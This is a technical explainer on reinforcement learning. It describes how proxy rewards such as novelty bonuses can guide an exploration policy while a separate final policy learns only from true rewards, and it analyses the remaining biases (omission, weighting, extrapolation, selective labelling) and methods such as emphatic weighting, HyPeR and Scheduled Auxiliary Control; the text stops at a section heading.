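# Using proxy rewards only to guide exploration while learning from true rewards

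## What it means to explore on one reward and learn from another

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The true reward measures what the designers want, but it often comes rarely or is hard to obtain. Designers then turn to a proxy reward, which is easier to obtain and comes more often but only partly agrees with the true reward. In chess, the true reward is for winning. A proxy could reward capturing pieces, but an agent that learns from it may capture many pieces and still lose the game.

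Two policies make it possible to use a proxy reward without training the agent to pursue it. One follows the proxy when choosing where to go and what to try, and the other learns from the resulting data using only the true reward.

### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. The record of one such step, $(s, a, r, s')$, is a transition. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's objective is the expected return, the sum of rewards over time,

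$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the relevant methods use the action-value function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if it instead acts optimally after taking $a$. An agent that had $Q^*$ would not need to plan, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest value.

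Q-learning is an algorithm for estimating $Q^*$ from experience. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each transition it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward its target. The target, in the brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, using the table's current estimates.

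This rule does not depend on which policy chose $a$. The reward and the next state depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the maximum is taken over every action in $s'$, regardless of which one the agent took next. A transition is therefore equally usable whether it came from a skilled policy, a random one or a human operator. Learning about one policy from data collected by another is called off-policy learning. On-policy methods instead learn about the policy that is acting, so they need fresh data from it whenever it changes.

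An on-policy method can learn from another policy's data if the data are reweighted, a correction that Q-learning doesn't need. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) weights each transition by the probability of its action under the learning policy, divided by its probability under the acting policy. But this ratio becomes very large when the acting policy almost never takes an action that the learning policy favours.

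Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, if the learning rates for each entry sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. As long as these conditions are met, it doesn't matter who chooses the actions, and the transitions can come from different sources because they need not be consecutive. But the proof covers only look-up tables. The algorithm may fail to converge correctly with other representations, such as neural networks, which are a common choice when there are too many states for a table. Also, no real run tries every action infinitely often, so the result depends heavily on which actions have been tried.

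Off-policy learning also lets the agent reuse past experience by storing transitions in a replay buffer and sampling from them repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan had already considered such reuse and warned that repetition biases learning towards the particular sample of rewards and transitions the agent has observed. In the limit, the agent learns the best actions for that sample instead of for the real environment.

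### Why sparse rewards make exploration hard

The simplest way to explore, known as ε-greedy, is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one occasionally. This works well enough when rewards are frequent but can fail completely when they are sparse. How badly it fails is easy to calculate in DeepSea, one of the test environments Schäfer and colleagues used.

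DeepSea is a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, drops one row at each step and chooses between moving left and moving right. It receives a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner, which it can reach only by moving right at every step. A policy that picks at random succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about once in a thousand episodes for $N = 10$ and once in a billion for $N = 30$, the largest size tested. Each move to the right also incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$. Until the first success, all the agent's evidence therefore favours going left, and an agent that acts on this evidence is less likely to find the reward than one that moves at random.

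A proxy can supply the missing guidance. The most common kind is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, usually based on novelty or surprise. A standard version gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ for entering state $s$, where $n(s)$ counts the visits so far, so less-visited parts of the grid give larger rewards. This encourages the agent to go right long before it has found the goal.

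### What goes wrong when the two rewards are added

The usual practice is to train a single policy on the true reward plus $\lambda$ times the proxy reward, with the weight $\lambda$ fixed in advance. However, the policy that maximizes this sum may not maximize the true reward.

Suppose an agent at a junction maximises the true reward plus $\lambda$ times a proxy reward, without discounting. The proxy gives 1 for each novel square. The upper corridor has one novel square and ends in a true reward of 1, so it scores $1 + \lambda$. The lower corridor has five novel squares and no true reward, so it scores $5\lambda$. The upper route is always better on the true reward, but the lower route has the higher sum whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the lower route scores 2.5 and the upper route 1.5. Better optimisation would not change the agent's choice, because the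 lower route is the best policy for the summed objective.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, illustrate the problem with a similar map. A smaller $\lambda$ would fix this case, but they found that different tasks need different values, and argued that the best value can also shift during training. In their experiments on Atari video games, adding a novelty reward to the game score helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, and clearly hurt performance in *James Bond*. Their method keeps the sum but adjusts the weighting automatically during training, to keep the agent's true reward from falling below what it could have earned without the proxy.

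The distortion from a novelty bonus fades as novelty wears off, but slowly. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the theoretical guarantees for such bonuses require them to decay more slowly than $1/n(s)$, which leaves the policy substantially biased after any practical amount of data. They also ran a test on a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. Every learner began with 20 episodes from a skilled policy that showed where the goal was, so exploration had little left to offer. A plain Q-learner quickly settled on the best policy, while a learner trained on the sum of reward and bonus kept leaving to visit new squares.

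### Two policies and one set of data

Whitney and colleagues tested a third learner, which had two policies, on the same grid. It learned the task as fast as the plain Q-learner and covered far more of the grid during data collection than either of the other two.

1. An exploration policy acts in the environment, guided wholly or partly by the proxy reward.
2. Each step goes into the replay buffer as a state, an action and a next state.
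3. The true reward for that step joins the record. The proxy reward stays out of it.
4. A final policy trains off-policy on these records, and it is the one that people use once training is over.

In the version of Schäfer and colleagues, the exploration policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r^{\text{true}}_t + \lambda\, r^{\text{proxy}}_t\right)\right],$$

while the final policy maximises the expected sum of $\gamma^t r^{\text{true}}_t$, estimated from the stored transitions. The fixed sum has not gone away; it has moved to the policy that nobody intends to keep. A badly chosen $\lambda$ can still send the explorer to the wrong places, but it no longer alters what counts as success for the final policy.

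Methods differ in how and when they use the two rewards. Whitney and colleagues train the exploration policy on the proxy alone and choose actions by multiplying the probabilities that the two policies assign, so an action is likely only if both give it weight. Scheduled Auxiliary Control, a method for robot arms, switches between policies within an episode. Exploration and learning can also happen at different times. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) first ran an exploration policy in simulated environments for a million steps without any task reward. They then computed the reward for each stored transition and trained a policy on the result. By relabelling the same transitions from a simulated walker with a different reward for each task, they nearly solved both standing and walking, but did less well on running.

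Whitney and colleagues call their task policy "unbiased", meaning that it reflects the agent's current best estimate of the optimal action, since only true rewards enter its training. The term describes the training objective, and the estimate itself may still be poor. They also observe that the coverage of the data, meaning how far it includes the states and actions a good policy would visit, limits what any off-policy method can achieve.

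### Rewards that are mostly zero and rewards that are missing

Step 3 assumes that a true reward is available, as it is in many robot tasks. If the reward is 1 when the block is in the box and 0 otherwise, a short program can label every transition in the buffer, and the many zeros are correct labels. Yarats and colleagues could relabel a million steps because they had a reward function they could evaluate at any state and action.

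When an expert has to look at each outcome to assign a reward, most transitions have no label. Their rewards are unknown, and filling them in with zeros trains the final policy to treat whatever the expert skipped as worthless.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show how unobserved rewards differ from sparse ones. The corridor has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent always receives a coin's reward but sees it only after pressing a button, which is penalized. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pressing it. Many exploration methods assume that unknown rewards are good. An agent using one of them goes to the near coin, doesn't see the reward, has no reason to revise its estimate, and goes back to the same coin. It still does this when every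 empty square gives a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, so sparse rewards are not what causes the failure.

The corridor is an instance of a monitored Markov decision process, a model in which a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who gives the reward and then leaves the room. The task stays the same, but the agent can no longer see the reward. If even one reward can never be observed, no method can guarantee the optimal policy, so they instead seek the policy that is best if every unobservable reward has its lowest possible value. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the reward is always observable (*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes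 (Mon-MDPs)*, 2025).

The basic two-policy design falls under that special case. When an expert must supply the labels, someone also has to choose which transitions the expert sees. If that choice is based on the proxy, the proxy influences the labels as well as the data.

### What the proxy can still do

Even when every transition has a true reward and the final policy never trains on the proxy, the proxy still affects that policy by influencing which transitions are collected. At the junction, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the exploration policy goes down and the buffer fills with lower-corridor transitions, all correctly labelled zero. If the exploration policy eventually stops favouring the lower corridor and tries the upper one a few times, the final policy has a reward of 1 to compare with the zeros and can learn to go up. If it never does, the buffer contains no transitions that show the upper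 corridor's reward.

Yarats and colleagues compared nine ways of collecting data for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. Eight were driven by some measure of novelty, surprise or diversity, and one was purely random. The random collector gave the best results. By their account, the others explored too much and took the arm into low-reward positions outside its workspace, while random motion kept the hand near its starting point. The final policies all learned from the same true reward, but how well they reached the target still depended on which method had collected the data. This remaining influence is called leftover bias, and anyone building a system with two policies has to ask how much of it there is and how to detect it.

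## How the choice of states visited can bias the final policy

A proxy reward used only to guide exploration can still bias the final policy in four ways. It can keep the agent away from states it needs to see (omission), change how much each state counts in training (weighting), leave some actions tried so rarely that their estimated values are badly wrong (extrapolation), or determine which outcomes receive a true reward (selective labelling). Each problem has its own remedy, which may not help with the others.

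### Omission

As at the junction, the final policy cannot learn about a reward that is missing from the replay buffer. Suppose the exploration policy reaches the true reward in any one episode with probability $p$, independently of the other episodes. The chance that $n$ episodes all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$, which is about how often random moves solve a ten-row DeepSea grid, 1,000 episodes miss the reward 37% of the time. A good proxy lowers that figure and a misleading one raises it:

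| Exploration | Chance of success per episode | Chance that 1,000 episodes all miss | Episodes needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful proxy | 0.01 | 0.004% | 300 |
| No proxy | 0.001 | 37% | 3,000 |
| Misleading proxy | 0.0001 | 90% | 30,000 |

The table uses a constant $p$, which suits a fixed proxy such as points for capturing pieces in chess. But a novelty reward fades over time, so $p$ may rise.

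Usually the data contain a few useful visits, and the designer wants to know whether there are enough. Theorists measure this with the concentrability coefficient,

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^*(s,a)$ is how often the best policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends a tenth of its steps on a pair that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, $C$ is at least 1,000. The exploration policy then has to run 1,000 times as long as the best policy would to collect the same number of examples of that pair. Because $C$ is the largest ratio and not the average, data that cover nearly all of the best route can still have an enormous coefficient if the agent seldom went through one particular door. If it never went through, $C$ is infinite.

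### Exploring for every reward at once

Nobody can calculate $C$ before training, because it depends on the best policy. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* by collecting data that cover whatever any policy might do. Their agent explores without seeing any reward. It then has to find a near-optimal policy for a given reward function from the stored data alone, even if that function was chosen to make this as hard as possible.

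They consider a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Data collection works as follows:

1. For each state $s$ and each step $h$ of the episode, the algorithm makes up a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method trains on this reward and produces policies that are good at getting to $s$ at that moment.
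2. The algorithm alters these policies so that they choose among all actions at random once they arrive.
3. It then runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and stores what happens.

Proxy rewards therefore guide exploration here too, but there are $SH$ of them, one for every state and step, so together they favour no particular task.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and no method can collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it then with probability at least $\delta$. With enough episodes, their data satisfy

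$$\max_{\pi} \frac{P^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

for every action in every significant state, where $P^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $h$. This is the concentrability ratio with all policies in the numerator instead of only the best one. For 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound is 16,000.

Leaving out the insignificant states loses little reward. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, so a policy reaches an insignificant one with probability at most $SH\delta$, and it can lose at most $H$ in reward when it does. Setting $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ keeps the expected loss to at most $\varepsilon/2$.

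The main theorem is that, with high probability, one dataset is enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. Apart from logarithms and a smaller term, the number of episodes grows as $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. This prevents the bias that comes from leaving important states out of the data, since the data can support a good policy whatever the true reward turns out to be.

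Such coverage takes many episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method with this guarantee needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, $S$ times as many as for a reward known in advance. In the example with 100 states, that is 1.6 billion episodes for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out the constant factor.

A two-policy system usually has one true reward, so it doesn't need data that work for every possible reward. Jin and colleagues left open whether a single reward, fixed beforehand but hidden during exploration, would require less data. An algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), partly answers this question. It handles a list of $N$ reward functions, and the amount of data it needs grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$ and only with the logarithm of $N$. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with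 Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends reward-free exploration from tabular problems to those with a linear structure, using the agent's uncertainty as the exploration reward. Neither result covers deep neural networks.

### Weighting

Data that include every state may still include some of them far more often than others. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, wrote this imbalance into the training objective. In an actor-critic method, one component (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) adjusts the policy to increase them. Their actor maximises

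$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\mu(s)\, V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following the final policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $d_\mu(s)$ is how often the exploration policy $\mu$ is in that state in the long run. The values depend only on the true reward. The weights depend on the exploration policy, and so on the proxy.

These weights are harmless if the policy can choose its action separately in each state. The same policy is then best under any positive weights, because the best action in one state never has to be given up for the sake of another. The gradient also shows this. Training settles where $\sum_s d(s)\,g(s) = 0$, where $g(s)$ is the contribution of state $s$. If each state has its own parameters, the sum is zero only when every $g(s)$ is zero, and then it is zero under any other weights too. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with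 Emphatic Weightings*, point out that the same holds for any policy flexible enough to bring every $g(s)$ to zero, which may be why large neural networks often do well without a correction. The weights can still affect how fast training settles. This argument does not cover states with zero weight, which are missing from the data.

How often each state appears in the training data can make the final policy worse when the policy cannot tell states apart, either because the agent's sensors do not detect the difference or because the network is too small to represent it. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 in region A and 0 in region B, while action 2 gives 0 in A and 2 in B, and the policy has to take the same action in both regions. If 90% of the data come from A, the average reward is 0.9 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2, so the policy learns to take action 1. If the agent is later always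 in B, it gets no reward, although action 2 would have given it 2 at every step.

The policy learns action 1 whenever more than two thirds of the data come from A. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change that, so a longer run does not help here, though it often fixes omission. A policy that could tell A from B would learn the right action for each region from the same data.

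Degris and colleagues at first claimed more for their method than they had proved, and later issued a correction limiting the theory to policies with separate parameters for each state. They added that when the exploration policy and the final policy visit very different states, and the final policy cannot distinguish many of them, it is unclear whether training improves the final policy in the states it visits.

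### Correcting the weights

Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, show that training can fail on a problem with only three states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$. The policy cannot distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$. Action $a_0$ is better in $s_1$, action $a_1$ is better in $s_2$, and taking $a_0$ everywhere is best overall. The exploration policy takes $a_0$ only a quarter of the time, so $s_1$ makes up 12.5% of the data and $s_2$ makes up 37.5%. Training drove the final policy towards $a_1$ everywhere, even though it began close to the optimum, with a 90% probability of $a_0$, and had exact values to learn from.

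The data gave $s_1$ little weight even though the final policy went there nine times out of ten. Emphatic weighting corrects this by giving a state extra weight if the final policy tends to arrive there from other states that matter:

$$m(s') = d_\mu(s')\,i(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,m(s).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and the designer sets the interest $i(s)$ according to how much a state matters in its own right. With an interest of 1 everywhere and no discounting within the episode, $m(s_1) = 0.125 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.575$ and $m(s_2) = 0.375 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.425$. State $s_1$ now has more weight than $s_2$, and training with these weights reached the best policy.

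Emphatic weighting with uniform interest gives the correct gradient for the objective $J$, but $J$ itself still weights states by the data. In the example with regions A and B, suppose each episode lasts one step. No state leads to any other, so the emphasis is 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and the policy still learns action 1. To change the outcome, the designer has to set the interest to $d_0(s)/d_\mu(s)$, where $d_0(s)$ is how often the final policy will start in $s$ when it is in use. If it always starts in B, the interest is 0 in A and 10 in B, and the policy learns action 2. Graves and colleagues get this ratio without estimating either distribution by setting the interest to 1 on the first step of each episode and to 0 afterwards, which works only if exploration episodes start where later ones will.

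The cost of the correction is variance. The agent estimates the emphasis with a running total,

$$F_t = \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

in which the ratios multiply from step to step. If the final policy has a 90% probability of taking actions that the exploration policy takes 10% of the time, each ratio is 9, and ten such steps in a row give a factor of about 3.5 billion before discounting. The estimate is right on average for a fixed policy, but a handful of rare episodes dominate it. The further the proxy pulls exploration away from what the final policy would do, the worse this gets.

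Graves and colleagues temper the correction by using $(1-\eta)\,i_t + \eta F_t$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In the three-state problem, $\eta = 0.5$ was enough to find the optimum. In a version with 11 states and longer paths, noise substantially hurt performance, and even the full correction performed much worse than a policy trained with the exact emphasis. Another option is to train a separate function to predict the emphasis, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. This variant did at least as well as training without emphasis in all of their tests.

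Other methods correct the state distribution directly. Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, weight each state by an estimate of how often the final policy visits it relative to the exploration policy. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019) instead keeps the two distributions close to each other. In a two-policy system, that would limit how far the proxy could lead the agent, whether the proxy is helpful or misleading. Neither method makes up for states missing from the data, since there are no examples of them to reweight. *Average-DICE* (2025), a more recent method for estimating such ratios, has to assume, as its predecessors did, that the data include every state the final policy visits.

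A recent compromise limits how long the ratios go on multiplying. When a method estimates the final policy's value over several steps, it has to correct for each action that the exploration policy chose. He, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies*, estimate the value of a hybrid that starts out following the final policy. In its simplest form, the hybrid continues at each step with probability $\beta$ and otherwise switches to the exploration policy for good. The correction from step $t$ onwards is

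$$C_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\rho_t\,C_{t+1}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the method applies the full correction and has all of its variance. At $\beta = 0$, it applies no correction and estimates how well the exploration policy does on the true reward. At $\beta = 10/11$, the hybrid follows the final policy for ten steps on average.

In simulations of dogs and humanoids where the learner reused its data heavily, training was unstable with the full correction and very slow with none. Partial corrections did better than both. An older compromise, which chooses between the two policies afresh at every step, gave a similar trade-off. So the experiments don't show that one long excursion is better than frequent switching, although He and colleagues construct a highway example in which it is, because changing lanes carries a penalty.

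When the explorer pursues a proxy, any $\beta$ below 1 mixes some of its behaviour into the final policy's value estimates. A state can then look bad merely because the explorer tends to leave it in search of novelty. He and colleagues prove that repeated improvement based on one-time excursions reaches the optimal policy in a finite problem, but in their proof the hybrid reverts to the previous version of the policy being improved. The proof does not cover reverting to a separate policy that pursues a proxy.

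### Extrapolation

Q-learning can learn inaccurate values even in states the agent visits often, because its target uses the maximum estimated value over all actions, including ones the exploration policy rarely tried. Even if the errors in these estimates average zero, the maximum tends to be too high.

Suppose a state has ten actions whose observed returns vary with a standard deviation of 1. One action has a true mean return of 1, and the proxy has led the agent to try it 10,000 times, so its estimate has a typical error of about 0.01. The other nine each have a true mean of 0.5, and the agent has tried each of them four times, so their estimates have a typical error of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the nine looks better than the best action. The highest of the nine estimates is about 1.24 on average, more than twice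 the true mean. When one of the nine looks best, the final policy picks the wrong action, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states because it enters their targets.

An agent that acts on its own estimates can correct an overrated action by trying it, getting a lower return than it expected and lowering the estimate. The two-policy design weakens this correction because the exploration policy follows the proxy and may not try the action again. The overrated action is also likely to be one that the proxy discouraged. The remaining bias therefore doesn't always make the final policy resemble the proxy, so a designer who looks only for proxy-seeking behaviour could miss it.

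In a table, an action that the agent never tried keeps its initial value. A neural network estimates the value by generalising from other states and actions, and the agent has no data that would show if the estimate is wrong. Q-learning's convergence proof also doesn't cover networks. He and colleagues use the term "deadly triad" for the combination that can make training unstable: off-policy learning, a function approximator such as a network, and updates that build on the agent's own estimates.

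This source of bias disappears when the data contain enough trials of every action that the maximum might select. In the example, 100 trials of each lesser action would cut the chance of a mistake from 79% to about three in a million. When collecting that many trials isn't possible, pessimistic training keeps the estimated values low for actions that the data do not support. Experiments with two learners on the same data show how much harm these errors can do.

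### Selective labelling

If true rewards are expensive, the designer may obtain them only for outcomes that the proxy picks out. Every label can then be correct and the labels as a whole still misleading. Suppose the agent tries each of two actions 100 times, and an expert judges only the outcomes that a proxy flags as promising:

| | Successes among all 100 outcomes | Flagged outcomes | Successes among flagged outcomes |
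|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 50 | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Action 2 | 40 | 40 | 30 (75%) |

Action 1 is better, but a final policy trained only on the labelled outcomes would choose action 2, because the proxy happens to be good at screening out failures of action 2 but not those of action 1.

Labelling a small random sample of the unflagged outcomes, and weighting those labels to represent the rest, removes the bias. If the expert also judges a tenth of the unflagged outcomes and each of these counts ten times, the expected success rates return to 50% and 40%. The designer has to know each outcome's probability of receiving a label, which must never be zero. The weighting again increases variance, because a few heavily weighted labels represent many unlabelled outcomes.

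Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, use proxies to bring that variance down. Their method, HyPeR, applies to contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision: the agent sees a context $x$ (such as a user's history), takes an action $a$, and nothing it does affects later contexts. Proxy rewards $z$, such as clicks and viewing time, are always available. The true reward $r$, such as a purchase, is available only when $o = 1$, which happens with probability $p(x)$. From each record, the method in effect estimates the final policy's true reward as

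$$\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\hat q(x,a')\big] + w\,\big[\hat q(x,a,z) - \hat q(x,a)\big] + \frac{o}{p(x)}\,w\,\big[r - \hat q(x,a,z)\big].$$

The function $\hat q(x,a)$ predicts the true reward from the context and action, and $\hat q(x,a,z)$ also uses the proxies. The weight $w$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. HyPeR trains the policy with the gradient version of this expression.

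The proxies add no bias, however poor they are. On average, $o/p(x)$ equals 1, so the two terms with $\hat q(x,a,z)$ cancel. The average of $w\,\hat q(x,a)$ equals the first term, so these two also cancel. This leaves the average of $w\,r$, which is the true reward the final policy would earn.

The proxies can change the variance of the estimate without changing its average. Suppose $w = 1$, the true reward is 1, and one outcome in five receives a label. Using labels alone, the estimate is 5 with a label and 0 without, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If the proxies predict a reward of 0.8, the estimate is $0.8 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ with a label and 0.8 without, and the standard deviation falls to 0.4. If the proxies wrongly predict $-1$, the estimate is 9 with a label and $-1$ without, and the standard deviation rises to 4. The average is still 1 in both cases. Takehi and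 colleagues prove more generally that variance falls if the proxies improve the prediction of the true reward, and that the gain is larger when labels are rarer.

The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the policy that collected the data must give every action some chance in every context, so HyPeR does not correct for omitted actions either. Second, whether a label arrives may depend only on the context. The flagged outcomes above break the second condition because their labels depend on the proxy. So does one of Takehi and colleagues' motivating examples, a shop that observes purchases only for products that users have clicked. The cancellation would still work if $p$ also depended on the proxy values, as long as the designer knew $p$ and it was never zero. A rule that labels only outcomes with high proxy values fails this requirement, because it sets $p$ to zero for all other outcomes.

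HyPeR can also give the proxies a weight $\gamma$ in the training objective (here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). If only the true reward matters, any weight above zero brings back the bias of a summed objective. Even so, in synthetic tests with few labels or little data, policies trained with a weight of 0.3 earned more true reward than those trained with a weight of zero, because the reduction in noise outweighed the bias. HyPeR also beat the alternatives on records from a video platform, where the true reward was how much of each video a user watched. But few real proxies are as informative as the ones in that test, since two of the four were computed from the watched share itself and stayed visible when the true reward was hidden.

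## Scheduled Auxiliary Control on a robot arm

A robot arm that moves at random almost never stacks one block on another, so an agent rewarded only for a finished stack has almost nothing to learn from. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) also rewarded the agent for simpler things, such as touching and moving the blocks. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), trains a separate policy for each reward instead of adding the rewards up, and switches between the policies while the arm is moving.

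### One policy for each reward

The method starts with a main task, which has a true reward $r_M$, and $K$ auxiliary tasks, which each have a proxy reward. A program computes all the rewards at every step, and the replay buffer stores them together:

$$\big(s,\; a,\; (r_M, r_1, \dots, r_K),\; s'\big).$$

No transition lacks a true reward, so selective labelling is not a problem here.

In the stacking task, the true reward is 1 while the smaller block rests on the larger one without touching the table or the robot, and 0 otherwise. There are 13 proxy rewards. Two use the touch sensors in the fingers, one to reward contact and the other to reward its absence. Two more reward moving the blocks, one for each block. The remaining nine reward positions of the blocks relative to each other: within 10 cm, above, below, to the left, to the right, and each of those four directions combined with being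 within 10 cm. No proxy specifically rewards a finished stack, but holding the small block just above the large one earns several proxy rewards, and from there the arm needs to do little more than lower the block and let go.

Riedmiller and colleagues call the policy for each reward an intention. The main intention is the final policy, and exploration uses a mixture of all the intentions, including the main one. They train together to maximise

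$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{T} \sum_{B} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid B)} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, T)}\, Q_T(s,a) \Big],$$

where both sums run over all $K+1$ tasks. $T$ is the task that the policy is learning, and $p(s \mid B)$ is the distribution of states that the arm visits while it pursues task $B$. The main intention therefore practises stacking from states that the arm reached while it was trying to touch a block, push it or keep away from it. This is what makes it possible to run the intentions one after another, because each learns to do its task from wherever the last one left the arm.

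The formula weights the states from every task equally. In practice, the learner samples trajectories from the replay buffer, so each intention's states count in proportion to how often that intention has acted. By choosing which intention acts, the scheduler therefore also affects how much each state counts in training the final policy.

### Learning from another policy's actions

Most of the actions in the buffer come from intentions other than the main one. To avoid the high variance of a full correction with probability ratios, SAC-X uses Retrace, an algorithm that Munos and colleagues published in 2016, which caps every ratio at 1. In its standard form, the target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is

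$$Q^{\text{ret}}(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t} \Big( \prod_{k=t+1}^{j} c_k \Big)\, \delta_j ,$$

$$\delta_j = r_j + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, Q(s_{j+1},a) - Q(s_j,a_j), \qquad c_k = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{b(a_k \mid s_k)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the intention being trained, $r_j$ is its own reward, and $b$ is the intention that acted. The buffer stores the probability with which $b$ chose each action. The error $\delta_j$ is the difference between the agent's value estimate at step $j$ and the reward it received plus its estimate of the value of what follows.

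The cap keeps the weight on later errors from growing, but small ratios still shrink it. If the main intention is only a fifth as likely as the acting one to choose each action, the weight after three steps is 0.008, and later steps have little effect on the estimate. A reward at the end of a long sequence therefore quickly affects the estimates for early steps only if the main intention was fairly likely to choose the same actions.

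The cap slows learning without changing what a table of values would converge to. Once the table holds the correct values for $\pi$, each $\delta_j$ averages zero for any given state and action, whichever policy was acting, and the average stays zero after the capped weights are applied. SAC-X uses neural networks, which have no such guarantee. Retrace also corrects only for the choice of actions, not for how often each state appears in the buffer.

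### Choosing which policy moves the arm

In simulation, each episode lasts 360 steps, or 18 seconds, and the scheduler chooses an intention at the start and again halfway through. The simplest scheduler, SAC-U, chooses each intention with equal probability. Even random choice helps, because one intention can leave the arm in a good position for the next. For example, after the arm has pushed a block, its hand is close to the block, so an intention that rewards lifting is more likely to succeed by accident.

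The learned scheduler, SAC-Q, keeps a table of true returns. Let $\bar R(T_{0:h-1}, T_h)$ be the average true return over the rest of the episode when the scheduler has already chosen the sequence $T_{0:h-1}$ and now chooses $T_h$. SAC-Q computes this average from the last 50 trajectories, since the intentions keep changing and older returns go out of date. It then chooses with probability

$$P(T_h \mid T_{0:h-1}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\bar R(T_{0:h-1},T_h)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{T'} \exp\!\big(\bar R(T_{0:h-1},T')/\eta\big)} ,$$

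which is known as a Boltzmann distribution. The temperature $\eta$ determines how greedy the choice is. If two intentions have average true returns of 2 and 1, the scheduler picks the better one 52% of the time at $\eta = 10$, 73% at $\eta = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $\eta = 0.1$. Riedmiller and colleagues write that the rule becomes optimal as $\eta$ tends to infinity, but their formula gives the reverse: a low temperature makes the scheduler greedy and a high one makes it choose uniformly.

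This table leaves out the proxy rewards, so the scheduler favours an auxiliary intention only if true reward follows it. But the table counts only true reward from the same episode, so an intention gets no credit for collecting data that the final policy learns from later. Until the arm earns its first true reward, every entry is zero and SAC-Q chooses uniformly, as SAC-U does.

### Stacking and tidying in simulation

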